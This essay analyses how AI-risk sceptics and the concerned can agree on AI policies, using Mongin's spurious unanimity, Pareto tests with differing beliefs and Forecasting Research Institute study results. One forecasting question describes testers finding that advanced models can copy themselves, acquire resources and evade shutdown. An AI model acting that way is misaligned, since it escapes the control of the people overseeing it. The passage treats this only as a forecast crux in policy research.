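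Amodei's change of mind partly supports both him and Hashim. Within five months, new evidence led Amodei to call for binding rules, as the plan required, but he already feared catastrophe. In August the technology investor David Sacks mocked the proposal as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answered that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor have also opposed such strong measures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes the costs of restricting what companies may release and recommends building society's capacity to withstand harm instead.

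Whether the concerned should sign a weak agreement depends mostly on how it affects the chance of a strong one. Suppose the reporting duty will pass only if they sign. On their forecast, the duty is worth about $100 billion after costs and the pause is worth $600 billion. Signing leaves them worse off if it lowers the pause's chance of passing by more than about 17 percentage points, perhaps because legislators think they have already dealt with AI. If it lowers the chance by less, or raises it, they should sign and keep campaigning for the pause.

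Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to think weak agreements help. They expect even the "easy" policies to be very hard to put into practice, and argue that if the two sides cannot achieve these, there is little hope for the radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want. This is plausible because a government without auditors or technical staff could not enforce a pause. It is less convincing to someone who expects superintelligence within two years, because an agency that takes three years to set up would be too late.

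The shared list can also grow to include stronger policies. In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that regulating AI development that no longer involves people, or fully closed-loop self-improvement, is more important and more tractable than limiting computing power or superintelligence. He thinks that people can stay in control while AI does most of the individual tasks, as long as they still check the work at enough points, and that a closed loop could remove those checks. He quoted a new statement by OpenAI that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". The joint essay had asked governments only to watch for something similar being done in secret.

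A rule against closed loops could pass the lowest-forecast test because companies would give up little by accepting it now. OpenAI says no such loop exists yet. If a ban cost $2 billion today and removed a fifth of the risk, its threshold would be 0.1%, just below the sceptics' forecast. If governments waited until companies could run a closed loop and expected to earn $100 billion from it, the threshold would be 5%, the same as for the pause. Both sides therefore have a reason to agree on this rule early.

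Their reasons would still be very different. In his July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement, and he doubts that self-improvement would produce superintelligence even if companies achieved it. He wants the rule because a closed loop could take decisions out of human hands. *AI 2027* would support it because it forecasts that the loop would end in superintelligence.

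## Checking whether the parties' reasons conflict

When the concerned and the sceptics support the same policy despite their sharp disagreement, officials will probably take this as a sign that the policy is good. How strong a sign it is depends on why each side supports the policy. If they expect it to have opposite effects, at least one side is wrong about what it will do, and their agreement is weak evidence for the policy.

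### Mongin's bridge

Most economists accept the Pareto principle, which holds that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, the French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2015) objected that the principle ignores people's reasons. He wrote the paper in 1997, and it influenced other economists for almost two decades before a journal published it.

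Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions of handicraft and simple farming. Its neighbour across the river has modernised fast, damaging its own traditions and environment. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between them if the people of the poor country agree. Some of them are tired of the old way of life, and expect the bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques that this way of life will disappear within a generation. Others treasure it, but think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so they expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone therefore wants the bridge.

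Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that the organisation should not use it to justify building the bridge. If the modernisers are right about the bridge, the traditionalists are helping to destroy what they want to keep.

He also shows how it arises in general. Take an event E and two outcomes, c and d. Option A leads to c if E happens and to d if it does not, while option B does the reverse. Let P be the probability that a person gives to something and U the value that the person puts on an outcome. The person prefers A to B if it has the higher expected value:

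P(E) × U(c) + P(not E) × U(d) > P(E) × U(d) + P(not E) × U(c)

Moving everything to the left side and factoring gives

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(d)] > 0

Suppose one person thinks E is more likely than not and prefers c. Both brackets are positive, so this person chooses A. Another thinks E is less likely than not and prefers d. Both brackets are negative, so their product is positive and this person also chooses A. The two disagree about everything the choice depends on, but their disagreements cancel out.

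Mongin concludes that an outside judge has no reason to endorse such a choice. A bare preference is not a reason, since it may reflect only a taste or overlook some of the consequences. The judge therefore has to rely on people's reasons for their preferences, and here those reasons conflict. The judge may still decide the bridge is a good idea, but only by siding with one group.

Under the standard theory of rational choice, if two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many choices on which they would agree for opposite reasons. A negotiator who keeps redrafting a bill until both sides will sign it could easily arrive at one of them. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) gives a political example in which every citizen wants the country to leave a union of states. Some want this because they expect independence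 to open the country to the wider world, and others because they expect it to isolate the country.

### A testing agency that both sides want

Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to create an agency that tests AI models before release. Without the agency, releases are equally likely to speed up or slow down over the next few years. One side wants slower releases and thinks the agency has an 80% chance of slowing them, because companies will have to wait for approval. The other side wants faster releases and thinks the agency has an 80% chance of speeding them up, because official approval will reassure customers.

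Suppose each side values the outcome it wants at 100 and the other outcome at 0. Each side's expected value is 50 without the agency and 80 with it, so both vote for the agency.

Now suppose they share a forecast. If both thought the agency had a 60% chance of slowing releases, the side that wants slower releases would expect 60 and still vote for it, but the other side would expect 40 and vote against it. If both put the chance at 30%, the votes would be reversed. Exactly one side wants the agency at any shared probability except 50%, where neither side has a preference.

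The two sides' expected values also add up to 100 at every probability they share, as they do without the agency. The agency can therefore only shift value from one side to the other, and its running costs reduce their combined value.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) describes a bet with the same structure. Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson argued about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz put the chance at 90% and Wilson at 10%, so they bet $100 on it. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and they agreed that the winner would buy a new one for $50. Each expected to gain $35, although together they were certain to lose $50.

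By contrast, both sides want to avoid a catastrophe and expect the reporting duty discussed earlier to make one less likely. They disagree only about how much the duty is worth. Neither side has voted against its own aims, because the concerned still get an expected benefit of $600 million for $200 million if the sceptics are right, and the sceptics get far more than they paid for if the concerned are right.

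Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, give an example from business. Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, but she doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is 30%. He invests $1 million in return for half the profit, and would do so at any probability above about 18%. Agnes gains at any probability because she risks nothing, so the deal does not depend on their disagreement.

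Some policies, such as independent testing of AI models, could be of either kind, depending on what the parties want from them. Each side may support testing in the hope that the results will favour its own view. If each side only wants material for its campaign, one of them will regret having asked for the tests. But if both would stop a model that failed and release one that passed, the tests are useful to both whatever their forecasts, because either side might be wrong.

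Opposing sides can also support the same procedure because each expects to win. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of the voters are on their side, so both groups back a two-thirds rule. A negotiator can check for this by asking each side whether it would still want the test, or the vote, if it expected to lose.

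### Testing an agreement at every probability between the forecasts

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a strict test, under which a deal is sound only if every party benefits according to each party's beliefs. They illustrate it with a woman who asks her father about a trade. He points out that if her beliefs are right, her partner is making a mistake, and she should have told the partner to stay away.

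When the parties dispute a single probability, checking whether their reasons conflict means asking whether they would still agree at every probability between their forecasts. A policy's net benefit to a party is p × r × L − C, which changes linearly with p, so a party that gains at both the lowest and the highest forecast also gains everywhere in between. With two parties, the negotiator only has to ask each of them, "Would you still sign if you accepted the other side's forecast?"

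Suppose Fran and Greg both support a rule that gives outside researchers access to AI models. Fran puts the risk of a disaster at 20%. She runs a non-profit that would have to do much of the testing, so she would support the rule only if she thought the risk was above 10%. Greg puts the risk at 1%, and because the rule would burden him little, his threshold is 0.5%. If they both came to accept a forecast of 5%, Greg would still support the rule but Fran would not. Her support depends on a forecast that Greg thinks is far too high.

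Gayer and colleagues give a similar case. Ada thinks her company has a 90% chance of succeeding, and is willing to work sixteen hours a day on it for three years. Her investor, Babbage, puts the chance at 30%. That is enough for him, since he risks only money, but he would tell his daughter not to do what Ada is doing.

Any safety policy that passes the lowest-forecast test also passes this one, because a threshold below the lowest forecast is below every probability between the forecasts. Fran's 10% is above Greg's 1%, so their rule would have failed the lowest-forecast test.

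This guarantee covers only the probability of the harm. If the parties also disagree about what the policy will do, as they do about the testing agency, the negotiator has to ask about that separately. Both sides' forecasts may also be wrong. As Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler point out, when people disagree, at least one of them must be mistaken, and then all of them might be. If the true risk were 0.01%, below both sides' forecasts, the reporting duty would not be worth its cost.

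For that reason, among others, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prefer a weaker test. They accept a deal if all the parties would gain under some single probability, even one that nobody holds. Similarly, a mother might approve a trade between her children if they can tell her one consistent story in which both gain.

| Policy | Do both sides back it at their own forecasts? | Is there any shared probability at which both would? | Would both at every probability between their forecasts? |
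|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fran and Greg's rule | Yes | Yes, above 10% | No |
| Testing agency | Yes | No | No |

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler offer the weaker test mainly as a contribution to theory. They also imagine regulators using it to decide whether to block a financial deal, and it makes sense for a regulator to be cautious about blocking one. Someone who wants to know whether an agreement is evidence for a policy needs the stricter test. If a policy passes it, a judge can endorse the policy without deciding whose forecast is right, provided that the truth lies between the forecasts.

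The weaker test is also easy to pass, by accident or design. Its inventors note that if the parties add one more possible future, in which the deal brings everyone eternal bliss, the deal passes because everyone would be justified in accepting it if they all believed in that future. The same problem could arise in debates about AI, which include many extreme futures.

The weaker test is also unreliable when the parties build up a deal in stages. In an example by Gayer and colleagues, two people would both gain from a first change at any shared probability between 33% and 40%, and from a second change at any shared probability between 60% and 67%. Each change passes the weaker test, but there is no shared probability at which both people would gain from the two changes together. The strict test doesn't have this flaw. A legislature that amends an AI law every year should compare the whole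 law with having no law, as well as checking each amendment.

### The duel and narrower versions of the principle

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, made Mongin's point with a duel. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight, and either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he should fight only if his chance of winning is more than about 83%. Both fight because each thinks his chance is at least 85%. If they agreed on the odds, their chances would add up to 100%, so they could not both want to fight. Fleurbaey (2020), in *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, gives the example of a war that both sides enter because both are confident of winning.

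Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they do not argue that the duel should not take place. They propose a narrower principle, under which society respects unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that the options depend on.

One reason to narrow the principle is mathematical. The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, showed that when citizens' beliefs differ, a government with consistent forecasts and values of its own can follow every unanimous preference only by copying the forecasts or the values of a single citizen. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar result for a more general class of preferences. Under the narrower principle, a government's forecasts and values can be weighted averages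 of everyone's.

This does not help much with AI. The narrower principle does not apply to the reporting duty, because the concerned and the sceptics disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. It also does not settle how much weight each side's forecast should get, which the two sides would dispute.

Agreement on a probability can rest on conflicting beliefs, and Dietrich calls such agreement "indirectly spurious". Suppose two legislators both put the chance of an AI disaster at 1%, and vote against the testing bill because its threshold is 2%. The first thinks that very capable AI has a 20% chance of arriving soon, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does. The second puts these chances at 5% and 20%. Multiplying gives 1% in both cases. If the first is right about the chance of arrival and the second about the chance of disaster, the risk is 4% and the bill is worth passing.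 If it is the other way round, the risk is 0.25%.

Dietrich therefore narrows the principle further, applying it only when people agree on the probability of everything. That removes the problem, but people on opposite sides of the AI dispute will never meet that condition.

He also offers a reason to prefer combining forecasts by multiplying them and taking a root. His example is a version of the duel in which the second man may have a better weapon. The first man thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, and the second thinks the first has a 15% chance. Both then learn that there is no better weapon. The first man's chance comes to 83% if a group averages the two forecasts and then updates the average, but 72% if each man updates his own forecast before the group averages them. Multiplying the forecasts and taking a root gives 80% in either order.

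This favours the square-root method over the simple average, and the choice between them decided what happened to Ann and Ben's bill in an earlier example. However, Dietrich's theorem fails when there are only two possibilities, such as catastrophe or no catastrophe, so it applies to AI forecasts only if people distinguish more than two outcomes.

Some people accept a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) argues that spurious unanimity can arise among such people even if they all accept the same range. For example, if everyone thought the testing agency had between a 20% and an 80% chance of slowing releases, perhaps neither side would firmly oppose it. People who want slower releases could point to the 80%, and people who want faster ones to the 20%.

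### Sharing the grounds for a judgement

Mongin considered a restriction like the 2004 one and rejected it. He thought that even when people agree on a probability and share all their values, their agreement may be no guide for an outside judge, and he gave an example with an urn.

The urn holds mostly black balls, say 99 black and one white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without showing it to anyone. A judge then asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd (one) or even (zero or two).

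Suppose both answer "odd". Someone who drew a black ball would have said "even", since the other person probably drew black too. So each must have drawn a white ball and assumed the other had not. The judge can work out that they drew two white balls, which is an even number. Both people were 99% sure of "odd", and both were wrong. If they had heard each other's answers, they would have changed their minds.

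Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a model can cause a disaster only if two safeguards both fail. One company tests the first safeguard and finds that it fails, but assumes that the second has only a 1% chance of failing. Another company tests the second, finds that it fails, and makes the same assumption about the first. Both tell the regulator that the chance of disaster is 1%. Once they compare results, they will see that neither safeguard would prevent a disaster.

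*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the same objection to the 2004 principle, that it can commit society to a choice everyone would reject after pooling what they know. It adds that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the principle could also pool their information for them.

Much of the evidence in the dispute between the concerned and the sceptics is public, so their position differs somewhat from that of the people at the urn. The urn example matters more for agreements among AI companies, which hold test results that outsiders never see. A regulator who hears that all the companies consider a model safe should ask each of them what it found, since their estimates alone could be misleading.

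### Whether the parties' reasons matter in politics

A politician might reply that laws need votes, and that voters don't have to have compatible reasons. Mongin largely agrees. He distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate if they come from the people. Voters can unanimously elect a president by voting tactically, even if some of them prefer a rival. The election is legitimate even though their preferences were not unanimous. Mongin thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty, but not one serious enough to call the idea into question.

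So if every legislator votes for the testing agency, the country should have one. Their conflicting reasons undermine only the further claim that the agency must be a good idea because both sides support it. Newspapers and lobbyists are very likely to make that kind of claim whenever well-known opponents agree.

Christian List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, describes a spectrum of views on what a group must agree on. At one end, the group needs to agree only on what to do and should keep its reasons private. List traces this view to Sunstein, though he notes that Sunstein meant it for judges. At the other end, the group must also decide on its reasons together and defend them in public.

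Kugelberg (2024), in *Strong Political Liberalism*, thinks that incompletely theorized agreements are defective even when the dispute is only about values. His example is laws that let religious bodies hire only men as clergy. Some legislators might want to repeal these laws because they suggest that women are inferior, and others because they limit women's choice of work. Kugelberg argues that a majority should agree on the reason as well as the repeal, so that citizens know the state's justification and can contest it.

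That would be hard to achieve with AI, and voting on reasons can change the result. Suppose a testing bill is worth passing only if the risk is serious and the tests would catch it. One legislator believes both claims, another believes only that the risk is serious, and a third believes only that the tests would catch it. Each claim wins a majority of two to one, so a legislature that votes on reasons must pass the bill. The bill would lose a direct vote by two to one. List describes the same pattern in a panel of experts on global warming.

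The joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team comes closer to Kugelberg's standard, because both camps endorsed the same reasons for audits and expert officials.

Moral agreements can rest on conflicting reasons too. Mongin makes this point with another version of the bridge example, in which everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. A group he calls the cynics wants the old way of life to go but would rather the poor stayed as they are, since better-off people make more political demands. The sentimentalists want to help the poor but regret losing the old way of life. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so both want the bridge. Mongin thinks a judge has no more reason to defer to this agreement than to the original one.

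An AI licensing law could attract the same kind of support. Suppose everyone knows that it will slow releases and transfer power from companies to the state. Some people want slower releases and dislike the transfer of power, while others have the opposite preferences. Both groups may vote for the law without disagreeing about any facts.

### What remains of the contrast between moral and factual disputes

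Whether the parties' reasons conflict is therefore separate from whether their dispute is moral or factual. The supporters of Sunstein's law on endangered species have different reasons, but a judge could accept all of them at once. The cynics and the sentimentalists agree about the facts, but their reasons conflict. The concerned and the sceptics disagree about a fact, but both can support the reporting duty for the same purpose.

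Conflicts over facts still differ from conflicts over values. The cynics and the sentimentalists know what they are getting, and each group prefers it to having no bridge, so neither has made a mistake by its own standards. In the testing-agency example, the two sides' forecasts cannot both be right, so at least one side is relying on a bad estimate. Unless the agency turns out to make no difference, it will work against one side's aims. Someone who cares about both sides therefore has a reason to worry about the agency that does not apply to the bridge, whose effects are known.

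Economists usually explain the difference by comparing beliefs with tastes. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, they should swap, because nobody can be wrong about preferring apples. If two people bet on the price of oil, at least one is wrong about the odds. Gayer and colleagues observe that people argue about whether a food is healthy, but not about whether someone should like carrots more than broccoli.

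Moral views do not fit neatly on either side of that comparison. People argue about them and usually think their opponents are mistaken. If moral views can be mistaken, then either the cynics or the sentimentalists are wrong about something too, and the contrast with forecasts is weaker than the economists' examples suggest. Even then, no finding about the bridge could show which of them is wrong, and both would still get the result they chose.

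A negotiator also has less reason to keep quiet about a factual conflict than about a conflict of values. Sunstein's argument from respect may be a good reason not to make the cynics and the sentimentalists defend their deepest values to each other, but it applies much less to forecasts. Gayer and colleagues say they would be troubled by a broker who could do business only by telling buyers that a share was sure to rise and sellers that it was sure to fall. A negotiator who tells one side that the testing agency will slow releases, and the other that it will speed them up, does the same thing.

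## Estimating how new evidence will move each side

Both sides may support a rule for compatible reasons, but new evidence about AI arrives every month, and a side whose forecast falls far enough will no longer want the rule. People can say how probable they think a future event is and how much it would change their forecast. A negotiator can use those answers to estimate which side is likely to stop supporting the rule.

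### What a consistent forecaster can expect

If Hana puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% but is certain that next year's safety tests will lower her estimate to 15%, she should say 15% today, because she already has her reason for it. If she is unsure what the tests will show, then by the same argument her present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts she might reach, weighted by probability.

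Let p be her forecast now and q the probability of some event, such as testers finding that an AI model can copy itself without help. If she would move to a after the event and to b without it, then

p = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Solving for b gives

b = (p − q × a) / (1 − q)

If Hana gives the finding a 25% chance and would then move to 35%, b is (20% − 8.75%) / 0.75, or 15%. Her forecast has a 75% chance of falling five points and a 25% chance of rising fifteen. A consistent forecaster can therefore know which way the evidence will probably move her, even though her expected change is zero.

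Economists call this property Bayes plausibility. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses it to show that new information reduces a person's uncertainty on average. The average of Hana's possible future forecasts stays at 20%, but she can expect to become surer one way or the other.

People who forecast a rare disaster by a fixed date are often in Hana's position. Their forecasts should fall gradually as long as nothing happens, but there is a small chance that something alarming will happen and raise them sharply.

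The rule also limits how likely a sceptic can think it is that evidence will change their mind. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to its rising above 1%, because that alone would push the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues make this point in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study.

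By the same reasoning, a sceptic at 0.12% must put the chance of reaching 5%, the decision threshold for the pause in the earlier example, at 2.4% at most. Some of the concerned may sign a weak agreement in the hope that evidence will bring the sceptics round to a pause, but the sceptics themselves must think this very unlikely.

The limit is much looser in the other direction. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% could consistently see up to an 84% chance that new evidence will lower their estimate to 5%, if they expected it to make them certain of catastrophe otherwise. So the concerned can more easily expect to stop supporting a pause than the sceptics can expect to start.

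### When a change breaks the agreement

A party has a reason to leave an agreement only when its forecast crosses its own decision threshold, so the forecast can move a long way without affecting the agreement. To show how this could happen, Rosenberg and colleagues give two sets of figures, which they chose to illustrate how much a typical participant could learn by 2030 from the most informative question in the study.

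A sceptic puts the risk from AI at 1% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of occurring. The sceptic would move to 3.37% if it occurs and to 0.41% if it does not. A concerned person starts at 25% and considers a different event, also with a 20% chance. This person would move to 6.2% if it occurs and to 29.7% if it does not. Both people are consistent, because each person's possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to the forecast they started with.

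Now suppose both support a safety rule. The threshold for supporting it is 0.5% for the sceptic and 5% for the concerned person, who expects the rule to cost more or achieve less than the sceptic does.

| Person | Forecast now | If the event occurs (20%) | If it does not (80%) | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.5% | Leaves with 80% probability |
| Concerned person | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 5% | Stays either way |
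| Sceptic with a lower threshold | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.1% | Stays either way |

The sceptic will probably leave after a fall of about 0.6 percentage points, whereas the concerned person would stay even after a fall of almost 19. The evidence that ends the agreement is likely to be that nothing happened, which newspapers won't report. If the sceptic's threshold were 0.1%, nobody would leave.

A party whose estimate has just crossed its threshold loses little by staying in the agreement. Suppose a rule costs $5 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. If the sceptic puts the probability of disaster at 1%, the rule's expected benefit is $10 billion. If that estimate falls to 0.41%, the expected benefit falls to $4.1 billion, $0.9 billion less than the rule costs.

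Some sceptics have low thresholds. One in the study wrote that the policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should be the same as to a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". Evidence that moved this person's forecast between 1% and 25% would not change the policy they favour. When the institute asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. If everyone shared the threshold of the sceptic quoted above, the two medians would lead to the same policy.

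### Eight weeks of argument

The institute ran the study in April and May 2023, with eleven participants on each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

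Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and wrote out the reasons for their forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes.

The concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of those six attributed this to the response of governments and the public, not to anything the sceptics had said. GPT-4 had just come out, and AI risk had become a public issue. One of the three cut their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because they now thought a slowdown in AI research was more likely.

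Misunderstanding does not explain the groups' disagreement. In a final survey, each group summarised the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other used. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that deeper understanding might take longer, and some participants complained that the other side had misread them.

The sceptics' change was smaller but would have mattered more for policy. The median concerned participant would support the reporting duty, the testing bill and the pause from the earlier examples at both 25% and 20%, because their thresholds run from 0.04% to 5%. The ban on fully automated AI self-improvement had a threshold of 0.1%, so the median sceptic would be indifferent to it at 0.10% and support it at 0.12%.

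The medians also don't show that some members of the two groups nearly agreed. By the end, forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned and from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics. A negotiator dealing with particular legislators should therefore ask for their own forecasts, because the median of their camp may be far from what any of them thinks.

Debates of this kind normally change few minds. Scholars who disagree about a theory also use the method, called adversarial collaboration, to design research together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports on a survey and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Most thought the work had improved their understanding of the problem, but the sample may be unusually positive because none of the 29 had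 dropped out of their project. These scholars could also run experiments on their disagreements, which people who disagree about extinction by 2100 cannot do.

The groups came much closer on a question with a longer horizon. The institute asked for the chance that AI would cause some severe harm in the next thousand years: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The median was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. They differed mostly about when it would happen:

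| Period of the severe harm | The concerned | The sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100%. The groups also gave similar chances, 88% and 90%, that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Yet the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

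A negotiator could use these answers to word an agreement around severe harm before 2100 as well as existential catastrophe. The relevant sceptic forecast would then rise from 0.12% to 7.6%, which is above even the pause's threshold. The sceptics' support for the pause would still depend on whether it also prevented the lesser harms, and on how much smaller those losses are. The negotiator could also see from the dates that the concerned are more exposed to new evidence. If humans are still in charge in 2060, most of the concerned will have been wrong about something important, while nobody alive today will see the median sceptic's date.

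### Which events would move them

The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts. Four questions received about an hour's work from each forecaster. Participants gave the probability of each event and the forecast they would hold if it happened, and the researchers used the formula above to calculate the forecast if it didn't.

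Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of an ideal shared crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it does not. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob 44%. Once they knew whether it had happened, nearly all of their disagreement would disappear.

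The real participants disagreed about growth almost as much as Alice and Bob did. The median concerned participant thought there was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic thought there was a 2% chance. But they did not agree on what the growth would mean, so learning whether it happened would leave most of their disagreement about catastrophe in place. If it happened, the median forecast of catastrophe was 26% among concerned participants and 0.5% among sceptics. If it did not, the forecasts were about 20% and 0.1%.

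The best shared crux was about a group now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down outside the laboratory. To measure how far this would close the gap, the researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. The typical pair were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned (both names are aliases):

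| Finding by 2030 | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present forecasts, before any finding | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Testers do not find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Using a probability between these to weigh the two outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the gap between Blake's and Yael's estimates of AI risk to shrink by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%. It would shrink only if the testers found nothing, which would move Yael towards Blake. A positive finding would hardly move Blake.

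Neither Blake nor Yael can expect their own forecast to change on average, but each can expect the other's to. Blake expects Yael's forecast to fall on average to about 21%, while Yael expects Blake's to rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Blake therefore has some reason to think that waiting will strengthen his position, which could make a sceptic less willing to sign now.

The groups' answers to some of the other questions show how differently they would react to the same news. When they answered, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was about 0.1%, and the concerned group's was between 20% and 25%.

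| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: probability | Sceptics: forecast if it happens | The concerned: probability | The concerned: forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts of catastrophe | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts whom the concerned trust accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
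| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| The US government requires tests before release | 10% | 0.10% | 80% | 21% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned would lower their forecasts sharply if leading alignment researchers changed their minds, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not move at all. So the question about alignment researchers was also the most likely to widen the gap, by about 10% for the typical pair. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of surprising new information. The result also suggests that members of a camp may leave an agreement together.

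The table can also help predict who would stop supporting a policy. Consider a sceptic whose forecast is 0.12% and who accepts the group's median answers about superforecasters. On those answers, there is a 5% chance that superforecasters will become much more worried, which would raise the sceptic's forecast to 1%. Otherwise, by the formula, the forecast falls to about 0.07%. This is below the 0.1% threshold for the ban on automated self-improvement, so there is a 95% chance that the sceptic will stop supporting the ban. The sceptic would still support the reporting duty, whose threshold is 0.04%.

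A concerned person who starts at 20% is less likely to withdraw support. If the alignment researchers halved their forecasts, this person would move to 6% and still support even the pause. A theoretical solution to alignment would bring them down to 2%, and they would then stop supporting the pause, but the median concerned participant gave such a solution only a 5% chance.

Several events that get a lot of political attention would hardly change either group's forecasts. These included a law requiring tests before release and US economic growth averaging 4% a year until 2030. The results of the required tests might still change the forecasts.

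Most of these questions will resolve in 2030, but at least one seems to have been settled already. In November 2026, a mathematician used Anthropic's AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which very probably counts as AI solving a novel mathematical problem. According to the medians in the table, this should leave the sceptics at 0.12% and the concerned at 20%, where they were at the end of the study. The proof amazed mathematicians, but it may have little bearing on an agreement about catastrophe because many people on both sides already expected AI to become very capable.

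The study may underestimate how much new evidence could narrow the disagreement. Participants considered one event at a time, and several surprises together might change their views much more. Stronger cruxes may also exist. Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find some, and they invite readers to try. But 2030 is only seven years from the start of the study and seventy years from 2100, so even good short-term questions might leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

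### What the first results have shown

The 2023 study followed a larger tournament that the institute ran between June and October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Neither group persuaded the other much, and by the end the median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

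By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters more so. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. The tournament also asked about scores on three standard AI tests:

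| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

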